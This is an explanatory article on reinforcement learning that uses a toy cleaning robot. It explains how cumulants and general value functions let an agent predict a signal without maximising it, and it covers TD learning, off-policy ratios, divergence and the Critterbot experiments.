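# Predicting a signal versus maximising it in reinforcement learning: cumulants and reward

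## Reward, return and value functions

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to act by trial and error. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and training adjusts the agent to maximise its total reward over time. The same methods can also teach an agent to predict a signal it isn't trained to increase, such as how often a robot's bumper will hit a wall in the next minute. Which part of the training makes an agent try to increase a signal rather than only predict it?

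Here, an agent "wants" a signal if its training shifts its choice of actions towards whatever makes that signal larger. This definition does not require the agent to have an inner life. The few equations of the learning method are therefore enough to tell whether an agent wants a signal.

### States, actions and policies

Time runs in steps. At step $t$ the agent is in a state $S_t$ and picks an action $A_t$. One step later it receives a reward $R_{t+1}$ and finds itself in a new state $S_{t+1}$, and the loop starts again:

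$$S_0, A_0, R_1, S_1, A_1, R_2, S_2, A_2, R_3, \dots$$

The state includes everything about the past that affects the future. Real robots have only incomplete sensor readings, so in practice the agent works with an approximation of the state.

A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. It gives a probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ for each action $a$ in each state $s$. For example, "always turn left" and "toss a coin" are both policies. An agent learns to behave differently by changing its policy.

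The reward is always a single number per step. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, give the example of a robot in a maze that receives −1 for every step before it escapes, so it does best by escaping quickly. They treat the reward as coming from outside the agent, even when it is computed inside the robot's body, because the reward defines the task and the agent must not be able to set it at will. Murphy (2025), in a survey also titled *Reinforcement Learning*, includes a diagram in which the agent computes its own rewards by comparing its internal state with an internal goal. In both accounts the agent seeks the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards. Whether the number is a goal depends on how training uses it, not on whether it is computed inside or outside the agent.

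### A robot with three actions

A toy cleaning robot is enough to make the definitions concrete. It has one state, so its situation is the same at every step and nothing it does now affects what it can do later. It has three actions:

| Action | Dust collected per step | Bumps per step, on average |
|---|---|---|
| slow | 1 | 0 |
| fast | 2 | 0.5 |
| ram | 0 | 1 |

"Ram" means driving into the furniture, which picks up no dust. The robot produces two signals, dust and bumps, and neither is a reward until a designer makes it one. Dust seems the natural choice and bumps a perverse one because people want clean carpets, but nothing in the table determines which signal should be the reward.

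### Return and discount

An agent that cared only about the next reward would often do badly, since a good move now can cost a lot later. What it maximises is therefore the return, a sum over the future:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_{t+k+1}$$

The number $\gamma$ (gamma), between 0 and 1, is the discount. A reward that arrives $k$ steps from now is multiplied by $\gamma^{k-1}$. With $\gamma = 0$ only the next reward counts, and as $\gamma$ approaches 1, rewards far in the future count almost as much as the next one. For tasks that end, such as a game of chess, the plain sum with $\gamma = 1$ works. The cleaning robot never stops, so without a discount, a robot that collected one unit of dust per step and a robot that collected two would both have an infinite return, and we could not use the return to compare them.

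We can also read the discount as a chance of stopping. *Developing a predictive approach to knowledge* (White, 2015), a doctoral thesis on robots that learn large numbers of predictions, treats $1-\gamma$ as the probability that the sum ends at each step. A discount of 0.95 then corresponds to looking 20 steps ahead, just as it takes six rolls of a die on average to get a three. The cleaning robot's discount of 0.9 gives it a horizon of ten steps.

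For a signal that holds steady at $x$, the sum has a simple form:

$$x + \gamma x + \gamma^2 x + \dots = \frac{x}{1-\gamma} = \frac{x}{1-0.9} = 10x$$

If the robot always chooses "slow", it collects one unit of dust per step, so its dust return is 10. About 6.5 of that comes from the first ten steps.

This calculation did not depend on dust being desirable, or on dust being the reward. One can take the discounted sum of any signal at all, so it makes sense to speak of the return of dust, of bumps or of room temperature. The sum also has a property on which nearly all the learning methods rely. The return from now equals the next value of the signal plus the discounted return from the next step:

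$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma G_{t+1}$$

For the slow robot, $10 = 1 + 0.9 \times 10$.

### Value functions

The return depends on things that have not happened yet, and some of them are random. A value function gives its average. The value of a state $s$ under a policy $\pi$ is the expected return for an agent that starts in $s$ and follows $\pi$ from then on:

$$v_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\,G_t \mid S_t = s\,\right]$$

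The related action value $q_\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows $\pi$. The subscript $\pi$ shows that the value depends on the policy. For example, the robot's state has a dust value of 10 under "always slow", but the same state could have a different dust value under another policy.

A value function is a forecast of future reward, though the word "value" suggests approval and causes a good deal of confusion. *Horde* (Sutton, Modayil and colleagues, 2011), a paper on a robot architecture of that name, describes the value function as a question about future reward and the agent's learned approximation as its answer, which is accurate to the extent that it matches the value function. The approximation can be perfectly accurate even for a terrible policy, in which case it correctly predicts little reward.

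### Temporal-difference learning

An agent learning to forecast the return can correct its prediction before the full return is known, as soon as it has a better estimate. Sutton and Barto illustrate this with a commuter who predicts how long the drive home will take. On leaving the highway, the driver expects 15 more minutes. Ten minutes later the car is stuck behind a slow truck and the driver expects another 10, which raises the estimate for the drive from the exit to 20 minutes. The driver can start correcting the original forecast at that point. A driver who waits for the outcome learns only on arriving home that the drive from the exit took 23 minutes, 8 more than forecast.

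Temporal-difference (TD) learning does this at every step. Sutton (1988) presented it as a way of learning numerical predictions. The agent keeps an estimate $V(s)$ for each state, and after each step it updates the estimate for the state it has just left:

$$V(S_t) \leftarrow V(S_t) + \alpha\left[\,R_{t+1} + \gamma V(S_{t+1}) - V(S_t)\,\right]$$

The update adds the signal that has just arrived to the discounted prediction from the new state, then moves the old prediction part of the way towards that total. The step size $\alpha$ (alpha) sets how far it moves. The quantity in brackets is the TD error, the gap between the old prediction and the slightly better-informed one. Updating before the outcome is known matters more for the robot than for the commuter, because the commuter eventually gets home, while a robot that never stops would never update its predictions if it needed the full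 return first.

Suppose the robot always drives slowly and learns to predict its dust return, starting from $V = 0$ with $\alpha = 0.1$. The first step brings one unit of dust, so the TD error is $1 + 0.9 \times 0 - 0 = 1$ and the prediction rises to 0.1. After the second step it is 0.199. Each update closes one per cent of the remaining gap to the true return of 10, so the prediction passes 5 after about 69 steps and comes within one per cent of 10 after about 460. The robot drives at step 460 exactly as it drove at step 1, because the updates do not change its policy.

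TD learning generally works this way when the policy stays fixed. Sutton and Barto report proofs that, when a table stores one estimate per state, the predictions converge to $v_\pi$ on average if the step size is constant and small enough, and with probability 1 if it shrinks at a suitable rate.

In the commuting example, Sutton and Barto use the elapsed minutes as positive rewards. They remark in a footnote that the rewards would have to be negative if the aim were to get home sooner, since an agent that maximised positive minutes would look for the longest way home. For prediction, the sign is a matter of convenience, and the learning works the same even though the driver would rather have less of this "reward".

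### Where the maximising enters

Another example from the same book has a reward but no actions. A marker starts in the middle of a row of five states and moves left or right at random until it drops off one end. The reward is 1 if it drops off the right-hand end and 0 otherwise. Without discounting, the correct value of each state is the chance of ending on the right from there: 1/6, 2/6, 3/6, 4/6 and 5/6, from left to right. TD learning brings the estimates close to these values. Nothing is maximised, because there is nothing to choose, so a signal can be called a reward and used in TD updates without being a goal.

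What does make it a goal is a further step, policy improvement. Once the agent has action values for its current policy, it can switch to a new policy that picks, in each state, the action with the highest value:

$$\pi'(s) = \arg\max_a \, q_\pi(s,a)$$

The greedy policy chooses, in each state, the action with the highest predicted return under the old policy. As Sutton and colleagues note, it is at least as good as the old policy in every state, and strictly better in at least one unless the old policy was already optimal. Repeating prediction and improvement leads to a policy with the largest expected return available.

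A small grid from Sutton and Barto shows the effect of choosing actions by predicted value. It has 16 squares, two opposite corners end the episode, and every move gives a reward of −1. An agent that moves at random takes 22 moves on average to finish from either of the other two corners, so the value of those corners is −22. The agent could predict this accurately and still keep moving at random. If it instead uses the same predictions to choose its moves, always stepping to the neighbouring square with the highest value, it finishes from either corner in three moves.

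An agent is trained to maximise a signal when training uses the signal, or a prediction of it, to make some actions more likely because they bring more of that signal. The simplest case is the $\arg\max$, which selects the action with the highest predicted return. Other algorithms adjust the policy's action probabilities directly, in the direction that raises the return.

In working systems, prediction and policy improvement are seldom separate steps. Sarsa, a common TD method for learning to act, updates its action values after every move while shifting its policy towards the one that is greedy with respect to those values. Its TD update looks just like the one for pure prediction, so someone inspecting the agent has to look at how it selects actions to find out whether the predicted signal is also a goal.

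Writing an agent's goal as one number rests on the idea that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be expressed as maximising the expected sum of a single signal the agent receives. Sutton and Barto call this the reward hypothesis and credit it to the computer scientist Michael Littman. The hypothesis is disputed.

### The word "cumulant"

If TD learning works for any signal, the signal needs a name that does not suggest a goal, and the field took a few years to settle on one. In 2011, Sutton and colleagues used "pseudo-reward". In one of their examples, a game pays a real reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and a pseudo-reward of 1 for every move. The sum of the pseudo-rewards is the number of moves left in the game, which is reasonable to predict. Maximising it would make little sense, because the best policy would be to stall. The name still contained "reward", and Sutton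 and colleagues dropped the "pseudo-" wherever they saw no risk of ambiguity, so the "reward functions" in their paper may be signals that no policy is meant to maximise.

White used "cumulant" instead, because the prediction accumulates the signal's future values. In the thesis, White states explicitly that the agent need not maximise the cumulant. In White's example, a car learns its policy from a conventional reward, a constant penalty for each time step, which trains it to arrive quickly. As it drives, the car can also predict several cumulants, including its fuel consumption and the temperature outside. The temperature has no obvious bearing on arriving quickly, but a forecast of it might be useful for something else. Sutton and Barto adopted the term in their 2018 edition, where they define a general value function, roughly a value function for any chosen cumulant, policy and horizon.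 They concede that "value function" may be a misnomer for something not necessarily linked to reward, and suggest "prediction" or "forecast" instead.

Reward is then one possible cumulant, the one that the agent's training also maximises. Not everyone uses the word this way. *Discovery of Useful Questions as Auxiliary Tasks* (Veeriah, Hessel and colleagues, 2019) credits the word to White but uses the reward hypothesis to introduce it as a signal "whose discounted sum must be maximized". In the paper's own experiments, the agent only predicts most of the cumulants. The word alone is therefore weak evidence of whether an agent maximises a signal or only predicts it, and the rule that selects the agent's actions is much better evidence.

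## How to ask an agent for a prediction instead of a goal

"How many bumps will there be?" is not yet a question that an agent can learn to answer. The answer depends on how the robot drives in the meantime and on how far ahead the count runs. A general value function (GVF) settles both. It is the expected return of a chosen cumulant, under a chosen policy, up to a chosen stopping point. Sutton and colleagues define it as a function with four inputs besides the state and the action:

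$$q(s,a;\,\pi,\gamma,c,z)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi,\gamma}\Big[\,C_{t+1}+C_{t+2}+\dots+C_T+z(S_T)\;\Big|\;S_t=s,\;A_t=a\Big]$$

The agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows the target policy $\pi$. Each step adds a value $C_k$ of the cumulant $c$ to a running sum. Each time the agent arrives in a state $s'$, the sum stops with probability $1-\gamma(s')$. Stopping in state $S_T$ adds the terminal value $z(S_T)$. If $\pi$ also chooses the first action, the result is a GVF of the state alone, $v(s)$.

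The ordinary value function is the special case in which the cumulant is the reward, $\gamma$ is the same in every state and $z$ is zero. The chance of stopping then has the same effect as discounting.

Sutton and colleagues call $\pi$, $\gamma$, $c$ and $z$ the question functions. The behaviour policy determines what experience the agent learns from, but it is not a question function because it does not change the correct answer.

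### Choosing a cumulant and a target policy

Almost any number can be a cumulant. *The Option Keyboard* (2021), a paper on combining learned skills, allows any function of the state, the action and the next state. Sutton and colleagues use a function of the state alone, which is only slightly more restrictive because the state can include the last action. The cleaning robot needs the wider definition because it has only one state, so a cumulant that depended on the state alone would be the same whether the robot drove slowly or rammed the sofa.

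The cumulant can be a raw sensor reading, or it can be 1 when some event happens and 0 otherwise. Murphy suggests events such as a loud bang or a tree appearing in the camera image. *Offline Learning of Counterfactual Predictions for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2020) mentions a measure of a self-driving car leaving the road, which is useful to predict but which nobody would want the car to maximise. A constant cumulant of 1 counts time steps.

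A GVF is a discounted sum, so if the room stays at 20 degrees and $\gamma$ is 0.9, the correct prediction for temperature is 200. Dividing by 10 gives a weighted average of the coming temperatures.

The target policy is the "if" part of the question. "How many bumps if I always drive slowly?" and "How many bumps if I always drive fast?" have the same cumulant but different answers, 0 and 5. The policy doesn't have to be a good one. *Affordance as general value function* (2020), which uses GVFs to model how an agent perceives what a situation lets it do, allows any relevant policy, whether or not it would maximise the cumulant. The agent also doesn't have to follow the target policy for long, because off-policy learning can use short stretches of experience that happen to match it.

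"If I go fast" is ambiguous, though. It could mean going fast for ever, which gives 5 bumps, or going fast for one step and slowly after that, which gives $0.5 + 0.9 \times 0 = 0.5$. The formula distinguishes these cases because $a$ is the action now and $\pi$ is the policy afterwards. A designer who wants the first prediction has to set both to "fast".

### Choosing where the sum stops

The continuation function $\gamma(s)$ is the discount written as a function of the state. A constant value below 1 gives a gradual horizon, as with the cleaning robot. If the value is 1 everywhere except in certain states, where it is 0, the sum is undiscounted and ends when the agent reaches one of those states. Setting $\gamma(s)$ to 0 at the charging station and 0.9 everywhere else combines the two, giving a forecast that weights later values less and stops at the next charge.

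A GVF's termination is hypothetical. It ends the sum being predicted without affecting the agent's movements, whereas termination in ordinary reinforcement learning ends the episode and returns the agent to a starting state. Sutton and colleagues give the example of a race. One prediction can stop at the halfway mark while the runners continue, but a runner's spouse may care about when the runner gets home for dinner. Many predictions with different stopping points can therefore concern the same stretch of experience.

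With $\gamma = 1$, the designer has to make sure that the agent will reach the stopping state, because otherwise a count of time steps may have no finite value. A slightly smaller $\gamma$ keeps the prediction finite but means it no longer counts steps. Suppose the robot is 20 steps from a wall. With $\gamma = 1$ until the wall, the prediction is 20. With $\gamma = 0.9$, it is $(1-0.9^{20})/(1-0.9)$, or about 8.8, and at 40 steps it is about 9.9. The discounted prediction barely distinguishes a distant wall from a very distant one, which may or may not matter, depending on its use.

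The terminal value is for questions about how things will be at the end, rather than what will add up along the way. To ask how far from its charger the robot will be when its battery runs low, the designer sets the cumulant to 0 and the terminal value to the distance. Some later definitions, including the one in *Affordance as general value function*, leave out the terminal value and specify a question by cumulant, policy and continuation alone. They can still express the same questions, because adding $(1-\gamma(s'))\,z(s')$ to the cumulant for arriving in $s'$ gives the same expected return.

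### Three questions written as GVFs

| Question | Cumulant | Target policy | Continuation | Terminal value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How long until I hit something if I keep driving forward? | 1 per step | always forward | 0 once the front proximity sensor passes a threshold, otherwise 1 | 0 |
| How bright will it be at the end of this wall if I follow it? | 0 | follow the wall | 0 where the wall ends, otherwise 1 | light sensor reading |
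| How likely is it that this machine's bearing will be what fails? | 1 on the step when the bearing fails, otherwise 0 | none, the machine simply runs | 0 once the machine has failed in any way, otherwise 1 | 0 |

The obstacle question comes from Sutton and colleagues, who tested it on a real robot. The answer is a number of time steps, each about 30 milliseconds long, so a prediction of 100 means roughly three seconds. They also asked how long the robot would need to come to a halt. The cumulant for that question is still 1 per step, but the target policy is "always stop", and the sum ends when a wheel's speed falls below a threshold.

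As with the count of moves left in a game, maximising these sums would be a different task from predicting them. The agent would avoid obstacles, or keep moving to avoid halting. In the obstacle question, the policy is to drive straight at the wall, and the agent only has to predict when it will get there.

The brightness question, adapted from another of their examples, needs a policy for following walls, which the robot may have learned by maximising some other signal. Brightness is still not a goal, because it was not used to choose the policy.

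The question about the bearing follows *General Value Functions for Remaining Useful Life and Failure-Mode Prediction* (Yan, Sarabi and colleagues, 2026), which forecasts how long a machine will last and how it will fail. The setting has no actions or decisions to optimise. The cumulant is 1 at most once and otherwise 0, so its expected sum is a probability, but only if the designer doesn't discount. If the bearing is certain to fail in exactly 20 steps, a continuation of 0.95 before the failure gives $0.95^{19}$, or about 0.38, instead of 1. Yan and colleagues point out that different predictions about one machine can use different discounts, so a designer can discount the remaining lifetime and leave the failure probabilities undiscounted.

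### The same signal under two equations

The cleaning robot shows where prediction and maximisation part. With a discount of 0.9, a steady signal has a return of ten times its value per step, so the table of dust and bumps per step becomes a table of returns:

| Policy | Dust return | Bump return |
|---|---|---|
| always slow | 10 | 0 |
| always fast | 20 | 5 |
| always ram | 0 | 10 |

An agent that maximises dust drives fast, while one that maximises bumps rams the furniture. If both also predict how many bumps "always fast" would bring, the correct answer for both is 5. The bump maximiser doesn't follow that policy because ramming the furniture brings more bumps. The dust maximiser does follow it, and gets 5 more bumps than it would by driving slowly, but they are a side effect and not its goal. It would still learn to drive fast if the bump sensor were unplugged.

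The signal is the same in each case, so the difference has to lie in the policy. *Offline Learning of Counterfactual Predictions for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* describes an ordinary reinforcement learning agent as having two questions to answer: how much reward a given policy will bring, and which action to take to get the most. Each has its own recursive equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman. Rosas, Hyland and Polani (2026), in *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making*, derive both within a single framework. For a cumulant $c$ with a constant discount, the Bellman equation for a fixed policy is

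$$v_\pi(s)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\Big[\,c(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[v_\pi(S')\mid s,a\big]\Big]$$

and the Bellman optimality equation is

$$v_*(s)=\max_a\Big[\,c(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[v_*(S')\mid s,a\big]\Big]$$

Here $c(s,a)$ is the average cumulant for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $S'$ is the next state. The bracketed terms have the same form, so the cumulant enters both equations in the same way. The fixed-policy equation averages over actions, using the probabilities that $\pi$ gives them. The optimality equation takes the maximum over actions instead, and it doesn't contain $\pi$ because the cumulant now determines the policy.

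If the signal is bumps and the policy tosses a coin at each step to choose between slow and fast, the average is a quarter of a bump per step, so $v = 0.25 + 0.9v$ and the value is 2.5. The optimality equation gives $v = \max(0,\,0.5,\,1) + 0.9v$, so the value is 10, the return for ramming. You can't always tell from a value which equation produced it, because the two can agree. For dust, the fixed-policy equation for "always fast" and the optimality equation both give 20.

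In learning, the two equations become two update rules. Suppose the robot has learned how many bumps follow if it takes one action now and drives slowly afterwards: 0 for slow, 0.5 for fast and 1 for ram. It then drives fast for one step and bumps once. To predict bumps under "always slow", it should move its estimate for fast towards $1 + 0.9 \times 0 = 1$, since the next action under that policy is slow, which has an estimate of 0. Q-learning, a standard method for learning to maximise, moves the estimate towards $1 + 0.9 \times 1 = 1.9$, because it uses the highest estimate for the next action, which is 1 for ram. With enough experience of all three actions, the Q-learning estimates settle at 9 for slow, 9.5 for fast and 10 for ram, so choosing the action with the highest estimate gives the policy "ram".

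A GVF can be for prediction or control, and Sutton and colleagues use the same four question functions for both. Their system consists of many small learners, called demons, each of which learns one GVF. A prediction demon is given a target policy, while a control demon's target policy is the greedy policy for its own estimates, which changes as the demon learns where the cumulant is large. The designer's choice of $\pi$ therefore determines which kind a demon is.

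Searching the code for a maximum is a less reliable way to tell whether an agent is maximising a signal. Methods that adjust action probabilities directly can maximise a signal without computing a maximum over actions. Code can also use a maximum only to build a terminal value, as in one example from Sutton and colleagues. One learner estimates the chance of hitting something soon after each action. The highest estimate is used as a measure of how near the agent is to an obstacle, and another learner predicts that measure for the end of a wall. Taking this maximum doesn't change the wall-following policy.

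### Predicting, learning to maximise, and acting on it

An agent can use a signal in three ways. It can predict the signal under a policy that the signal does not influence. It can learn which policy would maximise the signal without ever acting on what it learns. Or it can follow the maximising policy. The signal is the agent's goal only in the third case.

The policy has to be fixed only in the sense that the predicted signal does not alter it. It may still change for other reasons. While the dust maximiser is learning, for example, it may switch from slow to fast driving, and its prediction of its own bumps should then rise from 0 to 5. It is still only predicting bumps, because dust caused the switch.

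Q-learning can learn a maximising policy without following it. Murphy notes that the method can learn from any source of experience, including another system's logs. Murphy also notes that with one table entry per state and action, it provably finds the optimal values if it sees every combination often enough and the step size shrinks suitably. A robot that picks its actions at random could therefore learn how to maximise bumps. It would still ram the furniture occasionally, but only by random choice. Sutton and colleagues did much the same with a real robot, which moved at random while learning several policies for maximising sensor readings.

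You can tell the three apart by reversing the sign of the signal, training again and seeing what changes. With the sign reversed, each bump counts as −1, so the policy with the largest return is now "always slow".

| What the robot does with bumps | What it learns after the reversal | How it drives after the reversal |
|---|---|---|
| predicts them under "always fast" | −5 instead of 5 | as before |
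| learns the policy that maximises them, but drives at random | "slow" instead of "ram" | as before |
| follows the policy that maximises them | "slow" instead of "ram" | slowly, instead of ramming |

The "as before" entries assume that nothing else connects the learned numbers to the robot's driving. That assumption can fail in a real design, because a prediction that influences behaviour may also influence what it predicts.

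The test is better than watching the robot, because someone who sees it driving fast cannot tell whether it is maximising dust, motor noise, or something else that is highest when it drives fast. Reversing one signal at a time would distinguish these possibilities.

An agent that has learned a maximising policy may be able to start following it without further training. The random robot that has learned to maximise bumps, for example, needs only a line of code that hands control to the learned policy to start ramming. Learning a maximising policy therefore commits a design further to pursuing the signal than learning a prediction does, even while the policy is unused. An agent can also follow such a policy only part of the time. Q-learning agents commonly take the action with the highest estimated value most of the time and a random one otherwise, to keep exploring. The signal is still a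 goal for them because it affects which actions they choose.

You can tell from the four question functions whether the agent learns to maximise the signal, but not whether it acts on what it learns, because the behaviour policy is not one of them.

### What an error corrects

Suppose each fast step brings one bump or none, with equal probability, and the robot predicts 5 bumps under "always fast". After a step with a bump, the TD error is $1 + 0.9 \times 5 - 5 = 0.5$, and after a step without one it is −0.5. The positive error means only that the estimate was too low, and it gives the robot no more reason to drive fast than it had before.

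If the robot moves to a crowded room, where driving fast causes 1.2 bumps per step, the correct prediction for "always fast" rises from 5 to 12. A robot that only predicts bumps corrects its prediction and keeps driving as before. If the robot is instead maximising bumps as its reward, and sometimes tries driving fast, it will also switch to that behaviour, because 12 is more than the 10 it gets from ramming.

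The same error can serve both purposes. In actor–critic methods, the agent has a critic, which predicts the return, and an actor, which sets the action probabilities. Both learn from the TD error. For example, suppose an actor–critic robot in the original room has bumps as its reward and usually drives fast, and its critic correctly predicts 5. If it rams for one step, the error is $1 + 4.5 - 5 = 0.5$. If it drives slowly for one step, the error is −0.5. The errors on fast steps average zero. The actor therefore makes ramming more likely and slow driving less likely. Without the actor, the same errors would adjust only the forecast. To learn the forecast for "always fast" in particular, the robot would also have to leave the ramming and slow steps out of its updates.

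Once a prediction is right, its errors average out to zero and it stops changing, apart from some jitter. An agent that maximises may still change its behaviour. In the grid example, suppose the robot always drives slowly and correctly predicts that a single fast step would raise its dust return from 10 to 11. Its estimates need no correction, but a dust maximiser will switch to fast.

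## Learning many predictions from one stream of behaviour

An agent can follow only one policy at a time, so it must choose between goals that require different behaviour, but it can learn many predictions at once. The cleaning robot cannot drive fast to collect dust and ram the sofa to collect bumps at the same time. From one afternoon of driving, though, it could learn how much dust, how many bumps and how much motor heat would follow from always driving fast, and the same for always driving slowly. It only needs some driving at both speeds that afternoon and enough computing power to update every prediction before the next step.

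### Shared features and separate weights

The one-state cleaning robot can store each prediction as a single number. A real robot rarely gets exactly the same sensor readings twice, so a table with one entry per state would be of little use. The robot can instead describe its state $s$ by a list of features, $x_1(s), x_2(s)$ and so on. A common way to make these features is tile coding, which divides a sensor's range into intervals and gives each interval a feature that is 1 when the reading lies in that interval and 0 otherwise.

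Each prediction has its own weight for every feature, and its value is the weighted sum:

$$\hat v(s)=\sum_j w_j\,x_j(s)$$

Suppose the robot predicts bumps from two features. One is always 1 and has weight 1. The other is 1 when something is within 20 centimetres and 0 otherwise, and has weight 3. The robot then predicts 1 bump in open space and 4 near furniture. A temperature prediction would use the same features with different weights, so the robot computes the features only once per step, however many predictions it makes.

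A standard way to learn the weights is TD(λ), an extension of the TD rule. After a step from $S$ to $S'$ that brings a cumulant $C$, each prediction makes three small calculations:

$$\delta = C+\gamma\,\hat v(S')-\hat v(S)$$

$$e_j \leftarrow \gamma\lambda\,e_j + x_j(S)$$

$$w_j \leftarrow w_j+\alpha\,\delta\,e_j$$

The first is the TD error. The second updates a trace for each feature, which jumps when the feature is active and then fades. The third changes each weight in proportion to its trace, so an error also corrects the weights of features that were active a little earlier. $\lambda$ (lambda), between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the traces fade. With $\lambda=0$, an error corrects only the weights of features that were active in the state the robot has just left. With $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ both at 0.9, a feature that was active ten steps before a bump gets about 12 per cent of the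 correction given to a currently active one.

These calculations do not select actions or involve any other prediction's weights. A designer can therefore add a thousandth prediction without affecting the first 999 or how the robot drives.

### Learning about one policy while following another

As it stands, TD(λ) learns what will happen under the policy the robot is actually following. To learn about a different target policy $\pi$, the robot has to correct for the difference between $\pi$ and its behaviour policy $b$. It does so with the importance ratio:

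$$\rho=\frac{\pi(A\mid S)}{b(A\mid S)}$$

The ratio $\rho$ is large for actions that the target policy takes often and the behaviour policy takes rarely, and 0 for actions that the target policy never takes. It scales the trace, whose update becomes $e_j \leftarrow \rho\,(\gamma\lambda\,e_j+x_j(S))$.

The cleaning robot has one state, so it needs only one feature, which is always 1. With $\lambda=0$, the update is $V\leftarrow V+\alpha\rho\delta$. Suppose the target policy is "always fast" and the robot picks each of its three actions a third of the time. Suppose also that the step size $\alpha$ is 0.1 and the current bump estimate $V$ is 4. The ratio $\rho$ for "fast" is $1/(1/3)=3$.

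| What happens | Probability | TD error | Ratio | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fast, with a bump | 1/6 | 1 + 0.9 × 4 − 4 = 0.6 | 3 | 4.18 |
| fast, without a bump | 1/6 | 0 + 0.9 × 4 − 4 = −0.4 | 3 | 3.88 |
| slow or ram | 2/3 | irrelevant | 0 | 4 |

The average new estimate is 4.01, the same as if the robot had driven fast on every step. The estimate settles around 5, where the errors with and without a bump cancel. It fluctuates more than it would if the robot always drove fast, because the robot learns from fewer steps and gives each of them three times the weight. With a constant step size of 0.1, the estimate typically strays from 5 by about 0.6, compared with 0.35 for a robot that follows the target policy.

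In this example the robot could have skipped the slow and ramming steps instead of using the ratio. That doesn't work when the target policy mixes actions. Suppose the target policy chooses slow or fast with equal probability, so the correct prediction is 2.5 bumps, while the robot drives fast 60 per cent of the time, drives slowly 30 per cent and rams 10 per cent. If it only skipped the ramming steps, it would count fast steps twice as often as slow ones and settle at 3.3. The ratios, 0.83 for fast and 1.67 for slow, give the two actions equal total weight.

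With traces, the ratios of successive steps multiply. Three fast steps in a row have a combined ratio of 27 and happen once in 27 tries on average, so a few rare runs can dominate the learning. *Prediction in Intelligence* (Rafiee, Ghiassian and colleagues, 2019), an experimental comparison of off-policy methods on robots, included a method that avoids the explicit ratio for this reason, but it showed no clear advantage over the methods that use the ratio.

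### Why the estimates can diverge

When predictions for different states share weights, correcting the prediction for one state also changes the others. In off-policy learning, these changes can make the weights grow without limit.

A robot moves between a hall and a kitchen and never bumps into anything, so the correct bump prediction is 0 in both rooms. Its only feature is 1 in the hall and 2 in the kitchen. With a single weight $w$, it predicts $w$ in the hall and $2w$ in the kitchen, so $w=0$ is exactly right. The weight starts at 1, with $\gamma=0.9$, $\alpha=0.1$ and $\lambda=0$, and the target policy changes rooms at every step.

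For each unit of weight, moving from the hall to the kitchen gives an error of $0.9\times2-1=0.8$, and the weight rises by 8 per cent. Moving back gives an error of $0.9\times1-2=-1.1$ per unit, and because the kitchen's feature is 2, the weight falls by 22 per cent. A robot that follows the target policy makes the two moves equally often. Each round trip multiplies the weight by $1.08\times0.78=0.84$, so the prediction shrinks towards 0, as it should.

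Now suppose the behaviour policy leaves the hall on only one step in nine. The steps on which it stays have a ratio of 0, and the step on which it leaves has a ratio of 9, so the weight rises by 72 per cent instead of 8 per cent. The kitchen step is unchanged. Each round trip now multiplies the weight by $1.72\times0.78=1.34$, and after ten trips the robot predicts about 19 bumps in the hall, although there are none.

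The ratio corrects for how often the robot takes each action in a given room, but not for how often the robot is in each room. The robot spends nine steps in the hall for every one in the kitchen, so the hall's upward adjustments to the shared weight outweigh the kitchen's downward ones. The problem also depends on the rooms sharing a weight and on learning from the next prediction. With a separate weight for each room, the same experience would bring both predictions to 0.

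*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a tutorial, still lists instability as a major concern when off-policy control uses function approximation (shared weights in place of a table). It credits Leemon Baird with the classic counterexamples, from 1995.

Gradient-TD methods remove this kind of divergence. Ordinary TD learning treats the next prediction as a fixed target, even though the update may move it too. In the hall, raising $w$ to approach the kitchen's prediction pushes that prediction up twice as fast. A gradient-TD method takes this into account. The version called GTD(λ) keeps a second set of weights, $h$, which learn to predict the TD error from the features, and it uses them in a correction term:

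$$w_j\leftarrow w_j+\alpha\Big[\delta\,e_j-\gamma(1-\lambda)\Big(\sum_k e_k h_k\Big)x_j(S')\Big]$$

For the robot that lingers in the hall, the ordinary term pushes the weight up by $0.5\alpha w$ per step on average. Once $h$ has settled, the correction pushes it down by $0.69\alpha w$. The sum is negative, so the weight shrinks to 0. The correction requires twice as many weights and a second step size to choose. Emphatic-TD methods use only one set of weights and change how much each state counts.

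It is less clear how often divergence happens in practice, though Rafiee and colleagues describe it as rare. In one of their tests, a robot drove forward 90 per cent of the time, otherwise turned left, and learned how soon it would bump into something if it only drove forward. Ordinary off-policy TD did not diverge, and all the methods ended with similar errors, with gradient-TD's slightly lower. In a simpler test with a motor swinging between two angles, emphatic-TD was clearly best. They suggest that emphatic methods do better when behaviour stays close to the target policy, and gradient methods when behaviour is more random.

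### Thousands of predictions on one robot

*Multi-timescale Nexting in a Reinforcement Learning Robot* (Modayil, White and Sutton, 2011) describes some of the experiments that established this way of learning. The term "nexting" comes from psychology, where it means continually predicting what one is about to sense. The robot, called the Critterbot, followed the walls of a pen two metres square with a lamp on one side. It had 53 sensors and acted ten times a second. Tile coding turned the sensor readings into 6,065 features, of which exactly 457 were active at any time.

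The robot learned 2,160 predictions at once. The cumulants were the 53 sensor readings and 487 randomly chosen features, and the robot predicted each one at four time scales, from a tenth of a second to eight seconds. The predictions used about 13 million weights in total, which a laptop updated in 55 milliseconds of each 100-millisecond cycle. Most of the learning happened in the first half hour.

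Modayil and colleagues compared the learned eight-second light prediction with an offline optimum. They computed this optimum from more than three hours of recorded data by finding the weights that best fit the observed returns. By the end, the learned prediction was almost as accurate as the optimum. The remaining error came from the features, so more training could not have removed it. The prediction rose before the robot reached the lamp and fell before it left. It was less accurate when the robot stopped beside the lamp to cool its motors, which it did not usually do there.

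The robot followed a wall-following policy fixed by hand, except that it took a random action 5 per cent of the time. Its 13 million weights changed throughout the experiment without affecting how it drove, so it learned about only one way of driving.

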